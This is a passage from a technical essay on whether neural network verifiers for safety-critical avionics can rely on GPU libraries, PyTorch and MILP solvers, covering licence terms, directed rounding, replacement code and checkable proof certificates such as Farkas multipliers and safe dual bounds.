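In single precision u is 2⁻²⁴, so for 50 products γₙ is about three millionths. A verifier could lower each lower bound by this amount and stay sound without knowing the order of the additions. But the formula assumes that the hardware rounds every multiplication and addition correctly and that no number becomes too large or too small to represent normally. Emulated products need a different error analysis. The applicant therefore needs a reliable statement of which kind of arithmetic cuBLAS used, but not every detail of the library.

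The supplier can also change the component. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), which covers the CUDA toolkit and the driver, requires the user to agree that the toolkit's form and content may change without prior notice. The release notes show that parts can change separately, since NVIDIA patched cuBLAS between two toolkit releases and no longer bundles the driver with the toolkit. Existing CUDA 13 programs run on any driver from version 580 onwards, so two users of the same verifier build may have different drivers. An update can also introduce errors, and the notes list the release in which several wrong-result faults began.

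An applicant can avoid most of this by freezing the installation so that it receives no new releases. But an aircraft programme may last for decades, and the applicant may need to rerun the verifier whenever engineers retrain the network. Freezing works only while the hardware lasts and the licences allow the old version to run.

### What the licences cover

Of the three licences, only NVIDIA's mentions safety. PyTorch has a permissive BSD-style open-source licence, and Gurobi is covered by its *End-User License Agreement* (2025).

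| Term | CUDA toolkit and driver | Gurobi | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-related use | NVIDIA has not tested or certified it for life-critical systems | No clause | No clause |
| Warranty | None | For 60 days, the product will substantially match its documentation | None |
| Supplier's liability | At most US$10 | At most the fees paid in the past year | None |
| Source code | No reverse engineering | No reverse engineering | Anyone may read and change it |
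| Old versions | NVIDIA may end the licence if it considers continued use commercially unviable | Support ends three years after a major release | Users may keep them |

Under NVIDIA's safety clause, the user acknowledges that NVIDIA has not tested or certified the CUDA toolkit for use in connection with the "design, construction, maintenance, and/or operation" of a system whose use or failure could threaten human life. Avionics is the clause's first example of such a system. The clause covers design as well as operation, so it very plausibly applies to an applicant who runs a CUDA-based verifier on the ground and uses its verdict as evidence for a collision-avoidance network.

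The clause does not prohibit this use, but it makes the user solely responsible for meeting regulatory requirements. Another clause requires the user to indemnify NVIDIA against claims over products that use the toolkit "in or for" critical applications. Under these terms, the applicant cannot present NVIDIA's own testing as assurance for this purpose. The terms are poor evidence that cuBLAS gives wrong answers, because a company could attach the same liability terms to excellent software.

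Gurobi's license agreement defines an error as a reproducible failure to perform substantially as documented, so the customer has no claim to a correction if the solver accepts a slightly violated constraint within its documented tolerance. Gurobi also assigns its lowest support priority to models with severe numerical issues, and gives "single-precision fractional coefficients" as an example. Neural networks commonly store their weights in single precision, so a verifier's MILP models may well fall into this category.

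Gurobi's commercial customers may not "publish or otherwise make available" comparisons between Gurobi and a competing solver. An applicant who re-solves each model with HiGHS and wants to include both sets of results in a certification file would be wise to get Gurobi's written consent first. Gurobi's web licence servers also refuse versions that have passed the end of support. The company promises to help find a substitute licence, but an applicant who needs to keep an old version through a long programme should choose a licence tied to one machine.

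### The safety certificates NVIDIA holds

NVIDIA has safety certification for some CUDA software, but for use in vehicles. Burke's *Safe Travels* reports that the German testing body TÜV SÜD certified version 5.2 of DRIVE OS, NVIDIA's operating system for in-vehicle computers, to ISO 26262 at ASIL B. Automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest. NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future*, from April 2023, notes that this version includes CUDA libraries and TensorRT, a package for running trained networks.

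The hardware has separate assessments. The same announcement describes the DRIVE Orin chip as meeting ASIL D for systematic faults, which come from mistakes in development, and ASIL B for random faults. In January 2025 NVIDIA quoted TÜV SÜD's rail division as finding that DriveOS 6.0 conforms to ASIL D, "pending final certification activities". An unofficial copy of NVIDIA's safety page, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, lists that certification as complete.

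None of these certificates covers the desktop or data-centre software on which a verifier normally runs. NVIDIA's licence for the ordinary toolkit, last revised in January 2026, disclaims testing and certification for critical systems. Even its DRIVE licence, which covers the vehicle software, excludes critical uses unless the customer has an explicit warranty of compliance with automotive safety standards.

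The vehicle certificates still show that a supplier can put CUDA libraries through a safety assessment, so the demand is not absurd. An applicant could not simply move α,β-CROWN to the certified vehicle computer, because the verifier needs PyTorch, which NVIDIA does not list among the certified contents. For one fixed network, engineers could rewrite bound propagation as a short series of matrix products, minima and maxima using the certified libraries. They would need a warranty from NVIDIA that covers this use, and an aviation authority would have to decide how much credit to give an automotive certificate.

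Verifiers built on certified components would still have to deal with rounding. ISO 26262 addresses faults in development and hardware. A matrix product can be free of both and still round a lower bound upwards, because its designers intended it to round to nearest. Certified components would reduce the risk of a badly wrong result, but a proof would still need an error margin or different arithmetic.

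### Replacing the arithmetic

Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, already control their rounding. PyRAT comes from the French research organisation CEA and took second place in the 2024 verifier competition. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) describes a sound mode that chooses the most pessimistic rounding for each operation. PyRAT computes two floating-point numbers with the exact real result between them.

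PyRAT's sound mode works only on a CPU, where a program can set the rounding direction. PyRAT can also run on a GPU through PyTorch, but it cannot change the rounding mode there and so loses the guarantee. Even on a CPU, PyRAT stores and processes its data with PyTorch or the numerical library NumPy, so the sound mode makes rounding safe but leaves the library in the trusted base. An applicant would need to confirm that the installed version of the library applies the chosen rounding direction in every thread it uses.

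Directed rounding is possible on a GPU if developers write the low-level routines themselves. NVIDIA's chips let a programmer choose the rounding direction for individual instructions, but PyTorch's built-in operations do not. Müller, Serre and colleagues built their verifier, GPUPoly, this way (*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, 2021). GPUPoly represents every coefficient in a bound as an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up.

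Standard linear algebra libraries cannot do this, so the team wrote its own matrix multiplication around a custom multiply-and-add step. GPUPoly also widens each sum to allow for the different orders in which the network might add numbers when it runs. Its bounds therefore cover the network's possible floating-point executions, while PyRAT's sound mode covers the network in real arithmetic. An applicant whose network will run on an aircraft computer needs to know which of these claims a tool supports.

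Müller and colleagues report that this doubles the memory requirement and more than doubles the number of floating-point operations. Giving up the GPU can slow the verifier far more. GPUPoly was at least 190 times faster than an existing CPU implementation of the same bounding method, and it handled a 34-layer network with almost a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. Part of that speed-up came from better use of the structure of convolutional networks rather than from the hardware.

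For small networks, the restriction to a CPU may cost nothing. LeCates and Wu timed auto_LiRPA and their own tool on ACAS Xu, and both were faster on a CPU than on a GPU:

| Benchmark | Tool | CPU, average time | GPU, average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | auto_LiRPA | 6.19 s | 13.06 s |
| ACAS Xu | Luna | 1.41 s | 3.94 s |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | auto_LiRPA | 136.59 s | 25.37 s |
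| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | Luna | 44.88 s | 13.32 s |

The CPU times for CIFAR-100 leave out instances that at least one tool failed to finish within 300 seconds, so they understate the GPU's advantage there. These runs also computed only one set of optimised bounds per instance, whereas a full branch-and-bound search handles thousands of boxes at once and gives a GPU more parallel work. Even so, an applicant with a collision-avoidance network has little reason to reject CPU-only verification before trying it.

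GPUPoly reduces the number of trusted components, but it still depends on CUDA, the compiler, the driver, the chip and Cutlass, NVIDIA's library of templates for matrix operations. The licence terms also still apply. The developers gained control over the order and direction of rounding in the operations that decide the verdict.

A new implementation may still depend on the same components. Luna, a 20,000-line C++ program by LeCates and Wu, performs the same kind of bound propagation as auto_LiRPA without needing Python. They wanted a propagator that developers could build into verifiers written in other languages, and on the GPU Luna was roughly two to three times faster than auto_LiRPA on most benchmarks. But it uses libtorch, the C++ form of PyTorch, for its array operations. An applicant who switched to Luna could therefore remove the Python interpreter from the trusted base, but not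 PyTorch's arithmetic or the CUDA libraries.

### Replacing the solver

A linear programming solver is easier to replace than it looks, because a verifier needs only a valid bound, not the exact optimum. PyRAT represents the possible values of a neuron as a centre β plus a weighted sum of variables εⱼ, each between −1 and 1. Extra linear constraints on these variables tighten the description, but finding the neuron's lowest value then requires solving a linear program. Lemesle and colleagues chose not to use an outside solver for this, because such solvers are often unsound with respect to real arithmetic.

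They use the dual of the problem instead, which gives each constraint a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0. If the objective is Σαⱼεⱼ + β and the constraints are ΣAₖⱼεⱼ + bₖ ≥ 0, then any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound:

β − Σₖ λₖbₖ − Σⱼ |αⱼ − Σₖ λₖAₖⱼ|.

A minimal example is to minimise ε between −1 and 1 subject to ε ≥ 0. The answer is 0, and the formula reduces to −|1 − λ|. The bound is −1 at λ = 0, −0.5 at λ = 0.5, and exactly 0 at λ = 1. A poor multiplier makes the bound loose but never false. PyRAT can therefore search for good multipliers by ordinary gradient ascent, and only the final evaluation of the formula needs careful rounding.

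Whole-number variables are harder. PyRAT has another representation, the hybrid zonotope, that describes a ReLU network exactly, but computing its bounds requires solving an MILP. Lemesle and colleagues write that this leaves the hard part to the MILP solver and so far works only for small networks. A verifier can avoid the MILP by using its own branch and bound, which needs only bounds for each case, but it may then return "unknown" on problems Gurobi would have solved.

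The most ambitious replacement is alabsystems' *ny*, a verifier written in Rust. Its stated policy is to use no third-party LP, MIP, SMT or SAT solver on any path that leads to a verdict. It uses ay, a solver from the same developer, instead. ny attaches certified bounds on rounding error to the arithmetic behind its verdicts, and for some networks it can also output a proof for another program to check.

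The policy covers solvers but not GPU software. ny's default build can use graphics processors through general-purpose interfaces such as Vulkan, and it checks at startup that the device follows the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic. That check addresses the assumption behind a rounding-error formula, but a short test cannot establish that every later operation is correct. An optional build sends double-precision matrix products to cuBLAS, so an applicant who chose ny to avoid NVIDIA's libraries would need to leave that option off.

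### Proving the replacement correct

Developers can also prove that replacement code meets a specification. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, did this for a program written in Dafny, a language with an automatic proof checker. The program computes a limit on how quickly the network's outputs can change as the input changes. If the winning score leads by more than the outputs could change within a given distance, no input within that distance can alter the classification. They also found that earlier, unverified programs for the same test could wrongly certify results as robust.

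This tool has narrower uses because a single limit for the whole network is usually loose unless engineers trained the network with this test in mind. It is suited to checking whether small input changes can alter one classification, but it would rarely be tight enough to show that a collision-avoidance network behaves properly across a wide range of encounters.

Dafny relies on an SMT solver, so a proof of this kind adds another large program that must be trusted. But like a compiler, and unlike Gurobi, the solver runs once, when the developers verify the code, so reviewers have a fixed set of proofs to examine.

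A proof must also cover the code that runs. alabsystems uses Kani, a proof tool for Rust, to check a copy of ny's code for enclosing activation functions, but it has not finished tying that copy to the production code. Until it does, the production code could contain a mistake that the copy doesn't. The project also has Lean proofs for the mathematics of its certificates. Neither the Kani checks nor the Lean proofs show that the whole verifier is correct.

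### Whether new code is safer than widely used code

Replacing PyTorch means giving up a great deal of testing by its users. They run its common operations on many kinds of hardware every day, and would soon report a matrix product that returned obviously wrong numbers for ordinary shapes. ny has about 11,800 tests and four fuzzing programs, which feed it generated inputs. One of them checks that computed bounds enclose the network's actual outputs. But alabsystems calls ny pre-1.0 research software, and its public repository contains a single commit, so outsiders cannot see what went wrong during development or how long the present code has been stable. Luna has more than 45 test files and a much shorter history than PyTorch.

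The objection is strong for gross errors but weaker for the errors that matter most in a proof. People who train networks rarely notice a tiny rounding error, because training tolerates noise and the next step can compensate. They also have no reason to check whether a result lies on the correct side of an exact value. Years of successful training therefore give an applicant little evidence that PyTorch's results are valid bounds. Gurobi's record in logistics is limited in the same way.

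New code that computes lower and upper bounds can have a much clearer test. Every finite floating-point number is an exact fraction, so a test program can recompute a matrix product in rational arithmetic and check that each exact entry lies between its bounds. This is slow, but it gives a definite answer for any input. An ordinary cuBLAS product would regularly fail this test without being defective, because cuBLAS is not designed to produce one-sided bounds.

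The size of the replacement matters too. A general substitute for PyTorch would be an enormous project with many new opportunities for error. For ACAS Xu, however, developers could write the few operations that decide the verdict in code short enough for an independent engineer to read completely. The case for new code is good for that narrow use, but it weakens as the verifier has to support more layer types, larger networks and faster hardware.

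### What a cheap rewrite does not supply

The work of writing new code used to be a decisive argument against replacement, but AI programming agents have changed that. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes porting Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. Luna has only 20,000 lines. Vibecheck's success in VNN-COMP 2026 suggests that the same methods can produce a capable verifier.

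Developers porting a program, though, can compare their version with the original whenever they are unsure. A sound replacement for PyTorch's arithmetic must differ from the original, because the original's rounding is the problem. Checking that the two agree to six digits would catch many coding mistakes, but it would not show that the remaining difference is in the safe direction. Someone has to state what each routine guarantees, including on overflow and NaN, and justify the error analysis.

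Even less of Gurobi is available to copy, because its source is closed and its licence forbids reverse engineering. An agent would have to build a new solver or start from an open one such as HiGHS. A direct translation of HiGHS into Rust would keep its floating-point tolerances. The applicant could read the code, but the solver's "infeasible" answers would be no more exact than before.

Faster coding also does little for independent review. If one agent writes the code and the tests from the same mistaken idea of the ReLU's lower linear bound, the tests will pass. An engineer who derives the expected results separately can find that mistake, but that work does not speed up in proportion to the coding. A rewritten component would also lack years of operating records, however quickly it was written.

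Replacing a component also changes what DO-330 requires of the applicant, because code that the verifier's developers write is no longer an external component. This makes little practical difference at TQL-5. At TQL-4, the new arithmetic becomes part of the tool whose requirements and architecture the applicant must describe and verify. The applicant has more work than with PyTorch, but the developers are now able to do it.

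## The view that components may stay untrusted if their answers are checked

Researchers who favour checking answers see no need to rewrite PyTorch's arithmetic, which would be a lot of work, or Gurobi, which nobody outside the company can rewrite. The large programs search for a proof as fast as they can, with no assurance of correctness, and return enough data for a small program to confirm the result in exact or safely rounded arithmetic. If the small program works correctly and accepts the data, the property holds, whatever went wrong during the search. An error in CUDA or the solver can still waste time or turn a provable property into an "unknown".

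### The argument for checking answers

A "violated" verdict can already be checked, because the verifier returns a counterexample that anyone can run through the network. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out that a "verified" verdict normally comes with no such evidence. This concerns them because verifiers have bugs like any other program, and because rounding errors can build up as the search repeatedly manipulates large sets of floating-point equations. They want the verifier to return a certificate, which is data that a much simpler program can use to confirm the answer.

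Checking a verifier's answers is less direct than proving the verifier correct, but Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, considers such a proof close to infeasible for a mature tool. Developers of SMT solvers had the same problem and solved it by making the solvers output proofs and checking those proofs. Komendantskaya says the checker must be much simpler than the verifier, with strong guarantees that the checker's code is correct. Running a second full-size verifier and comparing verdicts would not meet these conditions.

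A tool in a verification competition can report a property as "verified" without having proved it. SobolBox, one of the tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026, samples a network's outputs, refines the extreme values by optimisation, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it found stay clear of a violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". If the contest required certificates, SobolBox could not earn points for these answers, because sampling does not produce a certificate.

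The developers of a checker also have to state which arithmetic the verdict refers to, a detail that a verifier's developers can leave vague. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) lists the mismatch between real-number verification and floating-point networks among the field's unsolved problems.

For an applicant, the main attraction is that a certificate is evidence about the submitted verdict itself. Six hundred clean tests are weak evidence about how Gurobi behaves on a new network, but a certificate for that network either passes or fails. The applicant can update PyTorch and the GPU driver freely, because the check doesn't depend on which versions produced the certificate. There may also be a regulatory benefit, since DO-178C asks for tool qualification when nobody verifies a tool's output. If a checker confirms every "verified"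 verdict, the applicant can argue that only the checker needs qualification.

This division of work has precedents outside neural networks. In *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024) verified an algorithm that chooses actions in systems with random behaviour, except for its LP solver. Instead of verifying the solver, they wrote a checker for its answers and proved the checker correct. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues, 2026) describes two LP solvers, QSoptex and SoPlex, that do most of their work in floating point and confirm the final result in exact fractions, which is often much faster than using exact fractions throughout.

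### A certificate that no solution exists

When a verifier asks a solver to find a counterexample, its proof depends on the answer "infeasible". For a linear program, a list of numbers is enough to prove that answer. Write the constraints as Av ≤ b, where v holds the variables. A Farkas certificate is a list of multipliers λ, one for each constraint, such that

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

The proof that this suffices takes two lines:

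- If some v satisfied every constraint, multiplying each constraint by its λ and adding them all up would give λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb.
- The left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is negative, so no such v exists.

Conversely, every infeasible linear program has such a certificate, by Farkas' lemma. A solver that correctly reports infeasibility can therefore, in principle, always supply one.

For the toy function N(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, the property N(x) > 2.5 has a very short certificate. A counterexample would need a ReLU output y ≤ −0.5, but the encoding contains y ≥ 0, or −y ≤ 0. Giving these two constraints the multiplier 1 and all the others 0 yields 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. Anyone can check this without knowing how the solver found the multipliers.

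Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives a checking routine with only three tests. It rejects a certificate if any multiplier is negative, λᵀA is not exactly zero, or λᵀb is not negative. The routine uses exact fractions, so it needs no tolerance, and it does no searching. Gokavarapu also proves that an infeasible system with d variables has a certificate with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, which helps keep stored proofs small.

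In practice, a floating-point solver's multipliers seldom make λᵀA exactly zero. The variables in a verification problem have known limits, however, so the terms do not have to cancel. It is enough that the combined constraint fails everywhere within the limits:

the smallest value of (λᵀA)v for ℓ ≤ v ≤ u is greater than λᵀb.

The checker finds that smallest value by setting each variable to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if the coefficient is negative. Isac and colleagues use a version of this check for equations, in which the multipliers may have either sign. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) builds on the same version. The check needs no division, which Isac and colleagues say makes it numerically more stable.

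### Repairing a lower bound that is slightly too high

Sometimes the verifier uses the solver to compute a minimum instead, and the property holds if the minimum is positive. The solver's floating-point minimum may be slightly too high, but its multipliers can still provide a valid lower bound.

Suppose the problem is to minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b and ℓ ≤ x ≤ u. Take any multipliers λ ≥ 0 and call r = c − Aᵀλ the residual, the part of the objective that the weighted constraints do not account for. Then every feasible x satisfies

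cᵀx = λᵀAx + rᵀx ≥ λᵀb + Σᵢ min(rᵢℓᵢ, rᵢuᵢ).

The equality only rearranges terms. The inequality uses Ax ≥ b for the first term and the worst value within the limits for the second. PyRAT's dual formula is the special case in which every variable lies between −1 and 1. Here too, a poor λ only makes the bound loose. Neumaier and Shcherbina published this safe dual bound in 2004. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024) uses it to check a solver's decisions afterwards.

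For example, the minimum of x₁ + x₂ subject to 3x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1, with both variables between 0 and 10, is 1/3. Suppose the solver returns the multiplier 0.333334 and therefore reports the lower bound 0.333334, which is too high. A verifier that trusted this bound would accept the false property x₁ + x₂ > 0.3333335.

The checker computes the residual for each variable, 1 − 3 × 0.333334 = −0.000002. Because it is negative, the worst case is the upper limit of 10, and the repaired bound is

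0.333334 − 2 × 10 × 0.000002 = 0.333294.

This is slightly below the true minimum, so it is valid, and it is still close enough for most purposes. The outcome depends heavily on the limits:

| Multiplier | Upper limit on each variable | Bound before repair | Bound after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333334 | 10 | 0.333334 (too high) | 0.333294 |
| 0.333334 | 1,000,000 | 0.333334 (too high) | about −3.67 |
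| 1/3 | 1,000,000 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With limits of a million, the same tiny residual makes the bound useless, and with no upper limit the bound would be minus infinity. Neural network verification is a favourable case because a bounded input box gives every neuron finite limits. These limits still need to be reasonably tight, since the bound weakens by the size of the residual multiplied by the size of the limit.

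The last row of the table shows another remedy. Hoen and Gleixner use continued fractions to look for a simple fraction near each floating-point multiplier. For 0.333334 the obvious candidate is 1/3, which leaves no residual, so the limits no longer matter. If that fails and the solver has supplied enough information about its final solution, they recompute that solution in exact arithmetic. As a last resort, they solve the linear program again with an exact solver. An applicant could follow the same order and run the slow methods only on the few problems that need them.

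A verifier has an easier task than a general user of LP software. Casablanca and colleagues' certificate contains both an upper and a lower bound, because their users want to know how close an answer is to the optimum. A verifier needs only a lower bound above zero. It also doesn't need exact fractions if the checker rounds every step of the formula so that the computed bound never exceeds the true value.

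### Certificates for the limits themselves

A valid certificate proves nothing about the network if the linear program encodes the network incorrectly. Gokavarapu proves that the four-constraint encoding of a ReLU is exact when its limits ℓ and u are valid, so the checker must confirm those limits as well. Otherwise it would accept the earlier example with the faulty limit u = 0, because the faulty program is in fact infeasible.

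A similar certificate works for limits. To show that the constraints Av ≤ b imply cᵀv ≤ τ, the verifier supplies multipliers with

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = cᵀ and λᵀb ≤ τ.

Adding up the weighted constraints gives the claimed limit directly. The checker starts with the input box, confirms the limits for the first layer, and then uses them to check the next layer.

A search may tighten limits thousands of times, and many of these steps contribute nothing to the final proof. Isac and colleagues therefore keep only one list of multipliers for each current limit and update it whenever the limit improves. The list always refers to the original constraints and the current case, so storage does not grow with the number of steps.

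Some valid steps do not follow from linear constraints. For example, if f = ReLU(b), then b cannot exceed f, so a new upper limit on f is also an upper limit on b. Isac and colleagues record such steps as lemmas, and their checker accepts only lemmas that match a fixed list of rules. Each rule becomes part of the trusted base, but an engineer can check a rule like the ReLU one by hand.

Checking cutting planes also requires a rule that uses the fact that the δ variables are integers, because multipliers alone cannot justify excluding fractional values that the linear constraints allow. Suppose the constraints imply 2δ₁ + 2δ₂ ≤ 3. Halving gives δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1.5, and because both variables are integers, their sum is at most 1. A checker can confirm the first inequality from multipliers and then apply the rounding rule. To use CPLEX's cuts without trusting CPLEX, α,β-CROWN would need such a derivation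 for each cut and would have to discard any cut that lacked one.

### Checking that no case is missing

Branch and bound produces one proof for each case it discards. A checker that confirmed every proof could still accept a false property if the verifier had omitted a case.

Isac and colleagues use a small network to show what a complete proof looks like. It has inputs x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first neuron receives x₁ − x₂, the second receives −2 times the first neuron's output, and the second neuron's output is the network's output. The question is whether the output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. It cannot, and the proof has three cases:

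| Case | Why it contains no counterexample |
|---|---|
| First neuron off | This needs x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, but x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 |
| First neuron on, second off | The output is 0, but a counterexample needs at least 0.25 |
| Both neurons on | The second neuron receives at most −2, but being on requires at least 0 |

If the verifier left out the last row, the other two would still be correct, but they would not answer the question.

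The checker therefore needs the tree of splits as well as the final cases. In Isac and colleagues' design, the checker first confirms that the root problem is the one the user asked about. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the on and off states of a ReLU in the network, and it adds the corresponding constraints to each branch. At the end of each branch, it applies the multipliers and looks for the contradiction. Because it works down from the root, it detects a missing branch immediately.

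Cutting the input box requires a slightly different check, which must establish that the smaller boxes cover the original region. This would be awkward with an unordered list of tens of thousands of boxes. Adding up their volumes is not enough, because an overlap in one place could hide a gap in another. The check is easy if the verifier records its cuts as a tree. For example, if it cuts an ACAS Xu box at 0.2 in the third input, one half must have 0.2 as its upper limit for that input, the other must have 0.2 as its lower limit, and the remaining limits must stay the same. The checker only compares stored numbers, so no rounding occurs. It would detect the gap if the halves used 0.2 and 0.2000001. It would also detect a box that the verifier had dropped after a NaN, because one branch would have no proof.

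MILP solvers work in much the same way. The choice of where to branch cannot make the result wrong, so Hoen and Gleixner check only the decisions to discard a case. They studied SCIP, an open-source solver that can report each case as it is discarded, along with the branching decisions that led to it. For a case it reports as infeasible, SCIP can also supply the Farkas multipliers. SCIP 10 can write a complete log in the VIPR format for a separate checker.

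When Gurobi reports only that an MILP is infeasible, it gives a checker no proof to check. The verifier can instead split the problem itself and use Gurobi only to solve linear programs, whose multipliers the checker can repair and test. This gives up much of a commercial solver's value, including its cutting planes and branching strategy, but an applicant could still use Gurobi's fast LP code without having to justify trusting it.

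Isac and colleagues tested their method with Marabou, a verifier that has its own LP solver. They tested four properties on each of 45 ACAS Xu networks, and Marabou reported that 113 of the 180 problems had no counterexample. The proofs for those 113 problems contained more than 1.46 million final cases. The check failed for 77 of these cases, in 16 of the problems. The team passed the 77 cases to cvc5, an SMT solver, which confirmed every one in under 20 seconds.

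All 113 verdicts therefore appear to have been correct, although some of the evidence for them was not. This is a good result for Marabou and for the method, because the checker caught faulty evidence that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But the 77 repaired cases depend on cvc5, a large program that would become part of the trusted base unless it also supplied a proof. Marabou began recording proofs only after preprocessing, so the certificates did not cover that step. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a later version that automatically runs a checker after a "verified" answer, although its proof mode supports only some of the tool's features.

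The original checker was an ordinary C++ program, so it did not meet Komendantskaya's condition about guaranteed code. Desmartin and colleagues addressed this in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024). Imandra is a theorem prover that can also run the programs it reasons about, and it calculates in exact arithmetic. They proved that if their checker accepts the evidence, the network has no counterexample. They justified the conversion of Marabou's multipliers into the form the checker expects only with a proof on paper. However, the checker tests the converted multipliers, so a mistake in the conversion would lead to a rejection instead of a false proof.

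### Treating the GPU's numbers as suggestions

The same approach works when α,β-CROWN proves a property by bound propagation, because checking the proof does not require trusting the parameters that take the most effort to find.

The slope α is one of them, since any value between 0 and 1 is valid. Take an input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.6.

Replacing the ReLU with αx gives y ≥ (α − 0.5)x + 0.6, so the lowest value over the box is 0.6 − |α − 0.5|. With α = 0.5 the bound is 0.6, which is the true minimum. With α = 0.7 it is 0.4, which is looser but still valid.

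The β values play a similar role when the verifier splits on neurons. In the case where a neuron is on, its input z is at least 0, so subtracting βz with β ≥ 0 cannot raise a lower bound at any point in that case, and the bound remains valid there. The verifier can then minimise over the whole box without enforcing z ≥ 0 separately. In the case where the neuron is off, it adds βz instead.

In the example, the output in the "on" case is 0.5x + 0.6. Its lowest value over the whole box is 0.1, but its lowest value where x ≥ 0 is 0.6. Subtracting 0.5x removes the dependence on x and gives the exact bound of 0.6. Subtracting 0.9x instead (β = 0.9) gives a bound of 0.2, which is poor but still valid.

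The checker must confirm that each α is between 0 and 1 and that no β is negative, which takes only simple comparisons. Values outside these ranges can produce false proofs. For example, y = ReLU(x) − 1.5x + 0.4 equals −0.1 at x = 1, but a slope of α = 1.5 would give a constant lower bound of 0.4 and falsely prove that y is positive. In the case x ≥ 0, β = −0.5 would give the same wrong bound.

Everything else that affects the bound needs recomputing or checking. For each box, a program on the CPU would have to do the following:

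1. **Limits on hidden neurons.** It computes ℓ and u for every neuron, layer by layer, with directed rounding. It cannot simply accept the GPU's values, because the upper line for each ReLU depends on them and a wrong limit can make that line cut through the function.
2. **Lines.** It uses the suggested α for the lower line. For the upper line, it can accept any suggested slope and intercept that put the line on or above the ReLU at both ℓ and u. The ReLU curve bends upwards, so a line that passes this test at both ends lies above it everywhere in between.
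3. **Final bound.** It works backwards through the network's weights with the suggested α and β values, rounds in the safe direction at each step, and confirms that the result is positive.

Most of the checker's computation goes into finding limits on the hidden neurons. The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which passes a range of values through each layer in turn, but LeCates and Wu describe the results as typically loose. The checker can tighten them by running a separate backward pass for each neuron that could be either on or off. The verifier optimises different slopes for different passes, and for upper and lower limits, so it has to export many sets of α values. If it mixes them up, the limits become looser but stay valid. The checker can save time by reusing the limits from a large box for all the smaller boxes inside it.

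The safe dual bound lets the checker use even more of the GPU's work. With α = 0.7 in the first example, the exact coefficient of x is 0.2. Suppose the GPU returns 0.1999, which would give a bound of 0.4001, slightly too high. The checker can treat the difference of 0.0001 as a residual. Since x lies between −1 and 1, the residual can lower the output by at most 0.0001, and subtracting that gives the repaired bound of 0.4. In a real network, the checker would multiply the residual at each neuron by that neuron's limits, so it would need good limits for this step too.

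A recomputed bound may fall below zero even though the GPU computed a positive one. The checker would then reject the case, and the verifier could split it further or look for better slopes. This should happen mostly when the original margin was tiny.

### How close published tools come

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) brings neural networks into the proof assistant Lean and includes a certificate format for this kind of check. The certificates contain limits on the hidden neurons, linear bounds for each layer, the α values, and optional entries that mark neurons as on or off. The checker repeats each step in Lean and accepts the certificate only if the supplied bounds agree with its own. Two of the team, Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang, lead the development of α,β-CROWN, so they know well what that verifier could export.

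George and colleagues tested the approach on 30 problems involving networks that classify handwritten digits:

| Where the bounds came from | Method | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Interval arithmetic | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | Backward propagation with fixed slopes | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | Backward propagation with optimised slopes | 6 | 14.21 s |
| CPU, unchecked | Optimised slopes | 13 | 8.39 s |
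| GPU, unchecked | Optimised slopes | 13 | 7.67 s |

The seven additional results from the GPU may be correct, but George and colleagues count a result as established only once the Lean checker has repeated it, which it had done for six. Interval arithmetic failed on all 30 problems, which shows why a checker needs the backward passes, even though they take more computation.

The experiment's arithmetic falls short of the full scheme. The Lean program used ordinary floating-point numbers for speed, without directed rounding, and Lean's proof system cannot be used to reason about those numbers. The program could detect a badly wrong matrix product from CUDA, but its verdict on a property that held only by a very small margin would still depend on rounding. The project is also still bringing α,β-CROWN's full branch-and-bound search into Lean.

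TorchLean includes a precise model of single-precision arithmetic, with proofs that its intervals enclose the exact results, but it is very slow. In a separate experiment, one stage of designing a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with this model. That stage mainly involved searching for counterexamples and adjusting the network, so the ratio can't be used to predict how long checking a certificate would take. A compiled checker that used the CPU's own rounding modes should also be much faster, though its developers would have to trust or test the processor's arithmetic.

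PyRAT on a CPU and GPUPoly on a GPU already compute bounds with safe rounding, but they do so during their own analysis. A checker could use the same arithmetic with the slopes and splits that α,β-CROWN had found. α,β-CROWN would mainly need to export its α and β values and the tree of boxes.

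## Do MILP solver errors lead to false proofs?

MIPVerify and similar tools accept an MILP solver's answer of "infeasible" without using a checker, which would catch a wrong answer. The risk to an applicant who does the same depends on how often solver errors lead to false proofs, since many lead only to false alarms.

### What Gurobi promises

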